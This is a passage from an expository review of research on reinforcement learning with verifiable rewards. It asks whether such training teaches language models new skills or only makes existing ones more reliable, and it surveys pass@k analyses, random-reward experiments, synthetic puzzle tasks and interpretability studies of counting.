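ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, challenged the conclusion that RLVR only narrows a model's range. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and regular updates of the reference model. ProRL argued that earlier runs had stopped too soon for new abilities to develop, and that the reversals appeared mainly in fields such as mathematics, where the starting models already had a lot of training.

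Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides could be right about different stages of training. In their analysis, training first strengthens good options that are already common. Once the model is almost certain to choose these, their probability grows more slowly, and a better option that the model samples only occasionally can start to catch up. This second stage happens only if the rare option earns more reward than the common one, so a careful count gains no advantage on questions where a lucky guess earns the same reward.

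Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote ProRL, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the argument about well-trained fields. On three kinds of puzzle, including one that requires colouring a network of 20 points, the first version was still ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown. Longer training can therefore extend what a model solves even when it is allowed a very large number of attempts.

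The starting model had also been trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The ProRL gains and losses are relative to that starting model, so they do not show what RLVR would add to a model trained only on ordinary text.

### When the reversals are real

Many published reversals are smaller than they look on a graph. The statistician Yang (2026) points out in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that neighbouring points on a pass@k curve use the same samples, so several points in a row below the other model's curve are not independent results. His test counts a reversal as real only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one. He applied it to nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of all four crossed, but only one of the nine models passed the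 test, and it failed after a correction for running several tests.

The limit on answer length also affects the result. A cut-off answer counts as wrong, so a tight limit can make a base model look less able than it is. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31 per cent of attempts and its RLVR version in 12 per cent, and their curves did not cross. The curves crossed at a limit of 16,000, but the evidence for the crossing was strong enough only at 32,000.

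Yang also used 1,060 competition problems that had not appeared in one of the models' training data, with 128 attempts per problem and the 32,000-token limit. Two RLVR models with 1.5 billion parameters showed real reversals. ProRL, for example, was 11.4 percentage points ahead of the model it was tuned from with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. Two RLVR models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

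The results for individual problems don't fit the idea that RLVR strengthens whatever a model was already good at and weakens the rest. The starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Many of the hardest problems became easier, but the trained model never solved about 3 per cent of problems that the starting model had sometimes solved.

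On those problems, the trained models usually converged on one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. In one case, the trained model's working included the overlap between two regions, which was needed to reach the correct answer of 179/250. It then abandoned this step and gave 89/125, which ignores the overlap, in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution for nine such problems. Even with 4,096 tokens of correct working, it reached the right answer in only 17 per cent of attempts. A trained model could thus still favour a plausible wrong answer after most of a correct procedure, even though the training had rewarded only correct answers.

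### Luck and reliability

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k on competition problems as well as on letter counts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Language models do not guess every number equally often, but a score based only on final answers still includes some lucky guesses.

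Researchers disagree about how often base models reach correct answers through correct reasoning rather than luck. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems their models could solve. The base model had produced at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead used another language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's reasoning usually passed even when several checks all had to agree. The automatic checker can make mistakes, but it covered many more solutions than anyone could read by hand. Yue and colleagues also found that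 the base model solved more programming problems than the trained model when both were given many attempts. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, so guessing cannot account for all of the base model's advantage.

A model that solves a problem only occasionally does not have a procedure for solving it. If it succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts, it still has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's training raised single-attempt accuracy on a difficult set of graph-colouring puzzles from 12 to 96 per cent. With 2,048 attempts, the models before and after training both scored 100 per cent, which hides the difference in their reliability.

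Accuracy on one attempt has the opposite weakness, since better guesses raise it too. It can help to look at both measures together. In one task from the same study, the model has to find the total number of legs on a list of animals, which takes only multiplication and addition. ProRL answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly on one attempt and solved only 30 per cent at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it was right about 93 per cent of the time on the questions it ever solved. The starting model rose from 4 to 40 per cent, so its equivalent figure was only about 10 per cent. Training made the model dependable on some lists of animals but left it failing on most of the others, even though the same steps would solve them all.

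## Experiments that try to teach a missing skill by reinforcement learning

Developers seldom publish all of their training data, so comparing released models rarely shows what the earlier model had learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on known data, or by inventing a task that is new to every model. They then apply reinforcement learning and test whether the model can do something it could not do before. The experiments below all use RLVR or deliberately faulty versions of its rewards, and none uses human preferences.

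### Settling on one format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 present solutions as Python code, in two distinct styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which part of the training data each later answer resembled. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, rewarding only correct answers.

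A small model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost every solution in the TinyGSM style within one pass through the problems. Most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. By the end of training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably lead models to the best format. One small model initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style, and training shifted it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model started with similar proportions but shifted to OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more often correct. It also ended up less accurate. A one-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, the format it had initially used least.

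Choosing among formats is reweighting, but it does not explain all of the improvement. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved, although it had only one format to use. Some of the larger models improved on the harder MATH-500 problems after training only on GSM8K, in one case from 33.4 to 43.8 per cent. The largest gains were in models whose pretraining included problems like those in MATH, and accuracy on a single attempt at AIME problems hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues did not withhold any particular skill, so their results show what reinforcement learning does with familiar kinds of solution, but not whether it can produce unfamiliar ones.

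### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when rewards are random or go to wrong answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and rewarded its answers at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a known wrong one and 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

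This Qwen model's existing habit of writing Python-style code explains part of the gain. It wrote such code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run it. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time and those without it 28.0 per cent. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 90 per cent. If each kind of solution had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from about 49 to 58 per cent. The model reached 71 per cent, so the shift explains less than half of the gain.

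Even random rewards can push a model in a particular direction. Shao and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of these experiments, limits its updates. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It also limits how far an update can change a token's probability, for example to 20 per cent up or down. A token with a probability of 0.1 can then rise no further than 0.12, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because a 20 per cent rise would take it past 1. Over many random updates, this favours tokens that were already likely.

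Memorised test problems are another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same Qwen model only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none from a newly released set. The team then generated new arithmetic expressions and repeated the training on them. Rewarding correct answers brought steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic.

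*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation based on limited updates and argues that strong models gain because random rewards fall on fewer wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in RLVR, treats the question as open.

More recent experiments suggest that memorised answers cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. In one experiment they replaced every training question with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised an OLMo model's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any arithmetic to learn from,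 so the model must already have had most of what it needed. However, the best run overstates the typical gain, and choosing it by test score relies on correct answers, which were not used in the rewards.

Mao and colleagues also trained two OLMo checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after mid-training began, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 percentage points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Even checkpoints with the same test score can differ in how much they gain from training. Two that started at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards.

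Random rewards can also damage a skill. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay and colleagues gave OLMo 3 random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. They argue that such training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favours, which helps only if those answers are mostly right. OLMo 3's answers on GSM8K were mostly right before training, so this explanation fits poorly unless the model did much worse on the training prompts.

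A higher score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model learned anything from the reward, especially for Qwen models. Researchers need to check that random rewards do not raise the score as much.

### A puzzle language the model had never seen

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes tasks no model could have met in pretraining. Some of these tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds machines to sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured marks, and the machine must accept some strings and reject others. It can remove the first mark, whose colour determines the next step, or add a mark to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing these machines, explained it in the prompt, and wrote new puzzles.

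In the most closely studied puzzle family, the machine has to accept every string that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800, so its true success rate was probably below about one in 4,000.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct machines failed because every answer earned zero. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that a machine passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but hardly any machines were fully correct. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete success, the model's success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving all the test puzzles.

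The partial credit probably made complete solutions just common enough to appear during training. Each step used 768 samples, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. If one sample in 10,000 was fully correct, a complete solution would appear about once every 13 steps, and training could slowly build on these successes.

This is strong evidence that RLVR can make a model reliable at tasks that the earlier model does not solve even with extensive sampling. The test puzzles were separate from the 742 training puzzles, so memorising machines would not have been enough to solve them. However, the model had very probably already seen pattern matching in ordinary programming languages during pretraining.

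Practice on other puzzle families could replace the partial credit, but only if those families were related to the target family. Puzzles about repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the target, while equally hard puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a binary number did not. On a harder family called PREPEND, the model never wrote a complete solution, even with partial credit.

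Sun and colleagues measured transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. The model sometimes succeeded at this before training, so from the start they rewarded only complete success. After training on six kinds of basic problems, it solved 50 to 75 per cent of slightly harder ones but fewer than 10 per cent of hard ones. It also solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two kinds, such as a container that both rotates and moves, compared with almost none before training. It still failed nearly every problem with unusual dynamics, such as a starting position that makes the ball repeat the same path forever. One might expect a general method for simulating collisions to cover these cases too, so the model probably learned something narrower.

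### Combining functions the model already knows

Researchers can also teach a model the parts of a skill without teaching it to combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes adjacent repeated characters, so "aab" becomes "ab". They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on correct solutions for single functions, leaving out the definitions so that the model had to remember what each name meant. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string. The test questions used functions that did not appear in the reinforcement learning stage.

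Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered about 5 per cent of questions with three functions and 1 per cent of those with four. Reinforcement learning on two-function questions raised these figures to about 30 and 15 per cent, but training on single functions left both near zero. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, used the same two-function questions and never exceeded 2.6 per cent on questions with three functions.

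The gain also grew when Yuan and colleagues allowed more attempts. On questions with five functions, the trained model beat the model it started from by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the gap should have shrunk with more attempts, as it did on the easier questions.

The model had learned to combine functions, but not reliably. If it applied each function correctly 90 per cent of the time and made no other mistakes, it would get 73 per cent of three-function questions and 66 per cent of four-function questions right. Its actual accuracy was much lower and fell faster as functions were added. Yuan and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the failures came from ignoring that the functions were nested. Afterwards none did, and most came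 from misapplying single functions. The model seems to have learned the overall plan but still made many errors in the steps, perhaps because intermediate results differ from the strings it had practised on.

Practice at combining steps with strings helped in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown, but had practised combining steps only with strings, reached 35 per cent accuracy with three numbers, compared with 17 per cent without the string practice. With four numbers, its accuracy was only about 6 per cent. A model that had practised with strings but lacked the basic steps of Countdown failed completely.

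Models that know two operations can't always combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu ran a similar experiment with two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, yet none solved any of the 150 test combinations in 64 attempts at each. Qu also trained versions on 100 or 300 worked combinations before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after reinforcement learning.

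| Worked combinations seen first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without worked combinations, two of the three models learned nothing. Gemma did learn, and Qu found a likely reason in its training records. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for learning to start. Yuan and colleagues' model had a similar but larger advantage, since it could already solve many two-function questions when given enough attempts.

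### Shortcuts built from single steps

It is hard to be sure that a large pretrained model's new solution was absent from its training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built a symbol game in which they could check every step. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more longer strings, and every rule also works backwards. If c expands into "ae" and a into "bc", then "bae" contracts to "bc", which contracts to "a". They pretrained a small transformer on random chains of these steps, each applying one rule, then rewarded it for contracting a long string to a given letter.

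Answers could contain at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, even the shortest solution that applied one rule at a time was too long, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", that did not appear as steps in the pretraining data. The reward depended only on the format and the last letter, so the model could also have earned the reward by producing false rules.

The pretrained model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although its training included only the three easier levels. Valid shortcuts overtook single rules after about 12,500 training steps, and the model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

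Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then stalled, and it produced many more false rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by how the two methods treat failures. GRPO strengthens a step that is more common among the successful answers to a prompt than among the failed ones. Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and a false rule appears in 2 of the successes and 8 of the failures. GRPO makes the rule less likely, because it appears in 50 per cent of the successes and 67 per cent of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the successes, including the two that contain the false rule. Preference pairs similarly contrast a correct solution with a wrong one, so this advantage is not unique to RLVR.

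Reinforcement learning produced few shortcuts when contractions rarely followed one another in the pretraining data. Making contractions more common overall, without putting more of them in sequence, did not help. The model apparently had to be pretrained on the steps in sequence before it could learn to compress them.

These shortcuts speed up a method the model already had. A model that applied single rules correctly and had enough space could solve the same problems without them. In the small transformer, each shortcut also applies to only one fixed string, so learning it is more like memorising that 7 × 8 is 56 than learning to multiply.

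Abdulsalam and colleagues tested for something more general by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. They used invented names for the operations and gave examples that removed one gate at a time. Again the length limit ruled out step-by-step solutions to harder problems, and the model rarely solved these in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts at four increasing levels of difficulty. When tested on new variables, it correctly applied the two shortcuts that training had required, one on all 20 circuits and the other on all 22. It also replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required this shortcut. "Y xor Y" is always false, so it can be dropped whatever Y stands for. This is good evidence that the model was using a rule that works beyond particular strings, though it still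 failed most of the hardest problems.

### Credit for steps on a single problem

In these experiments, rewarding only complete success (a sparse reward) often failed where giving partial credit (a dense reward) worked. Clay and colleagues compared the two on a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

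For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter judge model checked each solution for five steps, such as setting up the factoring and subtracting the pair counted twice. Credit ranged from 0.05 for an early step to 0.25 for the last, and all five steps together earned 0.6. The answer 118, which misses only the final subtraction, also earned 0.6, and the right answer earned 1.

Clay and colleagues started from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one fine-tuned to make a correct solution more likely, and one trained to make it less likely. The table shows what percentage of 128 samples gave the right answer.

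| Starting model | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.9 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| Trained towards the solution | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Trained away from the solution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unchanged model learned far more from the dense reward, as the theory of step rewards predicts. Under this reward, a solution that factored the equation and then made a mistake scored higher than one that never factored it.

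Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense reward can teach behaviour that a base model almost never produces. But with a success rate of 3.9 per cent, the base model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the dense reward made it reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

The model trained away from the solution never gave the right answer, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. That is the most a wrong answer could earn, so nearly all of its answers must have earned close to it. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relearned the intermediate steps, but it may just have settled on 118, which would earn the same reward. Partial credit could then lead the model as far as the last step but not to the answer that its earlier training had suppressed.

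The team also trained models to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. Qwen3-1.7B produced it in 0.5 per cent of samples before training. A sparse reward raised this to 10 per cent, and a dense reward, based on how many characters separated an answer from the quotation, raised it to 49 per cent. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and neither reward changed that. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5 per cent and reached 99.9 per cent with the sparse reward alone. The unchanged model started at a similar rate on the AIME problem but reached only 10.2 per cent, so the starting rate alone does not determine how much a model improves.

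These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make very rare outputs common, but they do not test whether the model learned a reusable procedure. Training and testing used the same prompt, so a model that had memorised one text would score 100 per cent. One way to check would be to change the range in the AIME problem to between −200 and 200. The method would then give 133 + 101 − 1 = 233, but a model that had memorised the original answer would still output 117. Clay and colleagues report that the successful solutions combined steps in ways that differed from the solution in their fine-tuning examples, which suggests more than copying. But they chose the five steps for this one problem, so the reward already outlined the solution.

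### From checked answers to preferences

In every experiment where a new skill appeared, the model already had its main parts, and training rewarded something short of the full skill. In Manufactoria, training rewarded the model for passing individual test cases. In the function and rewriting experiments, the reward was all or nothing, but the model could sometimes solve some of the training questions. Learning usually failed when either condition was missing. Qu's models that knew only one of the two operations improved only if they had also seen 300 worked combinations, which contained the missing operation.

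Preference tuning can meet the first condition as well as RLVR can, because both start from the same kinds of model. Counting letters, for example, requires spelling a word and adding one to a total, and current models can usually do both. The condition on the reward is harder to meet.

Noise in the reward does the most damage while a skill is still rare. Suppose that only one answer in 10,000 is right. An automatic check rewards only that answer, but a reward model that mistakes 1 per cent of wrong answers for right ones would also reward about 100 wrong answers. If half of the answers were right, the same error rate would hardly matter. Random mistakes may cancel out over a long run, but consistent ones will not. For example, a reward model that scores long or confident answers too highly would steadily push the model being trained in the wrong direction. *Checking the Checkers* likewise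 identifies the structure of the errors as one of the main influences on how training responds.

Preferences can also give partial credit, unlike a check of the final answer. Raters can prefer a nearly correct count to a careless one even when both totals are wrong, if they notice which answer came closer to being correct. This could serve the same purpose as the test cases in Manufactoria. Preferences over single steps reward progress more directly, though Step-DPO added only a little to what models had already learned from worked solutions.

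RLHF is more like these experiments than DPO on a fixed set of pairs is, because RLHF keeps sampling new answers and can build on a rare success. Clay and colleagues also cite earlier work in which DPO mostly strengthened answers that were already likely. A direct test of preference tuning would repeat Yuan and colleagues' training on pairs of functions but replace the automatic check with human judgements.

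## Studies of what happens inside the model

A network can contain most of a skill that never appears in its samples, so some researchers look for the skill in the numbers the network computes between input and output. Most of this work uses fairly small open models, and most studies of counting make the model answer without writing out steps.

### Probes, patching and steering

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while a feed-forward block works on one token's list at a time. The output layer then turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

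A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some fact from these activations. To look for letter counts, a researcher might run a thousand words through a network, record the activations at the tenth layer and fit a simple formula that predicts the number of e's. If the formula also works for new words, the activations contain information about the count. The network may not use that information, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it could be left over from earlier processing. A related tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there.

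Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, copies some activations from one run into the other and measures how far the answer moves:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer for the first prompt. If this preference is 2 on the first ("clean") prompt, −1 on the second ("corrupted") prompt and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference. A negative share means that the copied part weakens the preference for that answer.

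Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it writes. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made a vector for backtracking, which is when a model gives up one approach for another. They averaged a reasoning model's activations around the points where it backtracked, then subtracted its average activations over all the text. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made three models backtrack more often, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

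### Letter counts in the early layers

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, applied these tools to letter counting. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", with the correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. A model that ignored the word would score 33 per cent, whichever numbers it favoured, and the base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

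The instruction-tuned versions were hardly better. Most of them switched to answering either 1 or 2, and they scored around 40 per cent. With 10,000 prompts this is too far above 33 per cent to be luck, so the answers must have depended slightly on the word. But tuning mainly changed which numbers the models favoured. The comparison covers all the tuning each developer did, so preference tuning may have caused only part of the change.

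Probes did much better than the models. Datta and colleagues trained one for each letter and tested it on words it had not seen. From the activations at the last token of the word, the probes gave the right count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers of every model, whether or not the model's own answer was right. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost before that point.

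Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues found that the last layers increased the lead of the wrong answer over the right one. They conclude that the models compute the correct count and then suppress it. However, they calculated this from about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly. Some of the growth in the wrong answer's lead follows from that choice, since the wrong answer has to finish ahead on those prompts. Patching gave weaker support for their conclusion. In the same Qwen model, one attention head in the last layer consistently worked against the right answer, with a restored share of about −10 to −15 per cent. No single head carried the letter information to the answer.

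### What the probe may be reading

A probe can predict how often a letter appears in a word without reading a count from the model. *Character Information in Language Models* compares probes in 16 models with simple rules that use only the word and the letter. In its first set of questions, longer words tended to have higher counts, because a word needs some length to contain the same letter three times. A rule based on length alone was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Probes beat the best simple rule in only 2 of the 16 models.

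Even with word length equalised, the letter itself was a clue to the answer, because about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about the letter e. In a final version without this clue or the one from repeated letters, the best simple rule was right 40 per cent of the time. Probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points. The models do contain information about counts, but a careless test can hide or exaggerate it.

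Datta and colleagues also chose equal numbers of words for each count, so their counts probably rose with word length too. They argue that they needed no further controls because no test word appeared in the probe's training. The probe therefore could not have memorised the test words, but a rule based on length works just as well on new words. But even before the final redesign, the best simple rule in *Character Information* reached only about 61 per cent, so such shortcuts probably do not explain all of the accuracy Datta and colleagues found.

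Two further results in *Character Information* weaken the idea that models compute the count but fail to output it. The probes kept about half of their advantage over the simple rules when the prompt mentioned the word without asking a question. Much of what the probes detect is therefore stored information about the word's spelling, not the result of counting. When the models were given three solved examples before each question, the probes were only about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. Some of that gap may arise because the probes were trained on hundreds of examples.

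### Late layers that favour a fixed number

Probes also find counts when a model counts the words in a list, a task that does not require it to recall any spellings. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. The smallest Llama model always answered 8 and the next larger one answered 14, although probes predicted the count almost perfectly in both.

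In each of the three models that failed, Venkatesh traced the wrong number to a feed-forward block about nine-tenths of the way through the network. In the larger Llama model, the logit lens showed 10 ranked first for two layers before this block moved 14 back to first place. Switching the block off changed the wrong answer, which is better evidence than a probe that this part of the network matters. Separating the apples with commas made the same model answer 10. The smallest model fits this account less well, because the top-ranked number just before its block was 12, which is also wrong.

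The probes have a weakness here as well, because each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, and a probe that predicts the count may only be measuring the prompt's length. The larger models may also have relied on length. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly answered 10 for ten apples, but it also answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana".

Ait Hou and colleagues found that, for lists of different words, probes recovered the true length in 85 to 96 per cent of the cases that a model got wrong. They then tried to correct the answers by reversing and halving the output of one late feed-forward block. This fixed 20 to 25 per cent of the wrong answers for odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only about 5 per cent in a Gemma model that makes the same kind of mistake. In one of the Qwen models, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182. These results are inconsistent with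 a simple mechanism that suppresses the right answer and can be switched off.

The pattern also appears with video. *RepProbe* (2026) reports that when models are shown videos of repeated actions, the number of repetitions can be read from their final activations, but the models tend to answer with the same few numbers.

### Connecting the count to the answer

If a model already contains a count but doesn't use it, training might only have to connect that count to the output. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) tested this most directly, mainly with Qwen3-8B. The model read a short passage and had to say how many things of a given kind, such as cats, it mentioned. Probes predicted the number with an R² above 0.99, accounting for more than 99 per cent of its variation.

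Garcia explains the model's failure by comparing directions in the space of possible activations. A probe reads the count along one direction, and the output layer has another for each digit. If the count direction is at right angles to a digit's direction, changing the count does not affect that digit's score. Their similarity was at most 0.032, about what two random directions would give, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

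To repair the connection, Garcia either retrained only the output layer's weights for the nine digits or added a small trainable correction to the attention weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when answers were limited to the nine digits and when the model could write anything.

| Change to the model | Digits only | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Probe supplies the number | 98.7 | 96.0 |
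| Retrained digit outputs | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| Corrected attention weights | 96.0 | 83.1 |

The retrained digit outputs failed completely in free writing because the model did not begin with a digit. It typically began by writing that it needed to count, which retraining the digit outputs could not prevent. The same repair can therefore look like a large success on one test and a total failure on another. The 83.1 per cent for the attention correction is an average over five training runs that mixed three tasks. Three runs trained only on counting objects reached 94.5 to 97 per cent.

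The low scores before the repair also understate the model's ability. When Garcia used the chat format and let the model reason in writing, it got 91 per cent right without any change to its weights. It could already count in writing, and the repair taught it to give the number immediately. Conde and colleagues may have done something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on letter counts.

Garcia infers from the success of the attention correction that the fault lay in how the network passes the count along. But in a comparison with one training run for each part of the network, correcting the attention weights gave 63.5 per cent accuracy, while correcting the feed-forward blocks gave 96 per cent. Garcia attributes the higher figure to a general gain in capacity, since the logit lens showed little improvement in how directly the output layer could read the count. Training can evidently produce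 the right answers in more than one way, so a successful repair does not prove that the network had already computed the count.

### Elicitation with a narrow reach

Still, these results suggest that elicitation could plausibly explain at least some gains in counting. If the activations already separate words with three r's from words with two, an update that favours "3" over "2" could strengthen the link from that difference to the output and improve the answers for many words at once. Without that difference, the model would have to learn to count or learn a rule of thumb during training. Rewards or preferences for bare numbers could therefore improve counting more than the small amount of information in each judgement suggests. None of the counting studies tested this by training a model on preferences.

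*Character Information* also offers weak evidence that tuning makes such connections in practice. Six of its 16 models had been tuned in some way. Given three examples, these six answered letter questions correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the base models. In the tuned models, more of the information that a probe could read also lay in the directions that the output layer uses. But all six belonged to the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, so the differences could come from their pretraining.

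Connecting a model's internal count to its answer does not necessarily give it a procedure that works on every kind of text. Garcia trained the digit outputs on ordinary sentences about five kinds of object. Accuracy on three other kinds rose by about 53 percentage points, to 65 per cent. On the artificial passages from the main test, the retrained model scored 18 per cent, slightly below the 20.7 per cent it scored before this training. The model encoded the count along largely different directions in the two formats, so connecting one to the output did not connect the other. If letter counts behave similarly, tuning could make a chatbot count letters reliably when asked one way but not another.

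Elicitation of this kind also requires that the model already represent the answer internally. On GSM8K problems, Garcia's probes found almost nothing (R² of at most 0.016), presumably because the model has to work through several steps before it has an answer. In such cases, tuning has no existing answer to connect to the output, so it has to change the steps the model writes.

### How models add

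Addition is a useful comparison because models do it well enough for researchers to study a working mechanism. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that matter when a model solves a short sum in one forward pass. They found that many of these neurons each apply a simple rule, such as responding when one of the numbers lies in a certain range or when the result has a certain remainder. For 36 + 59, one rule might favour answers in the nineties and another might favour answers ending in 5. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually produce 95.

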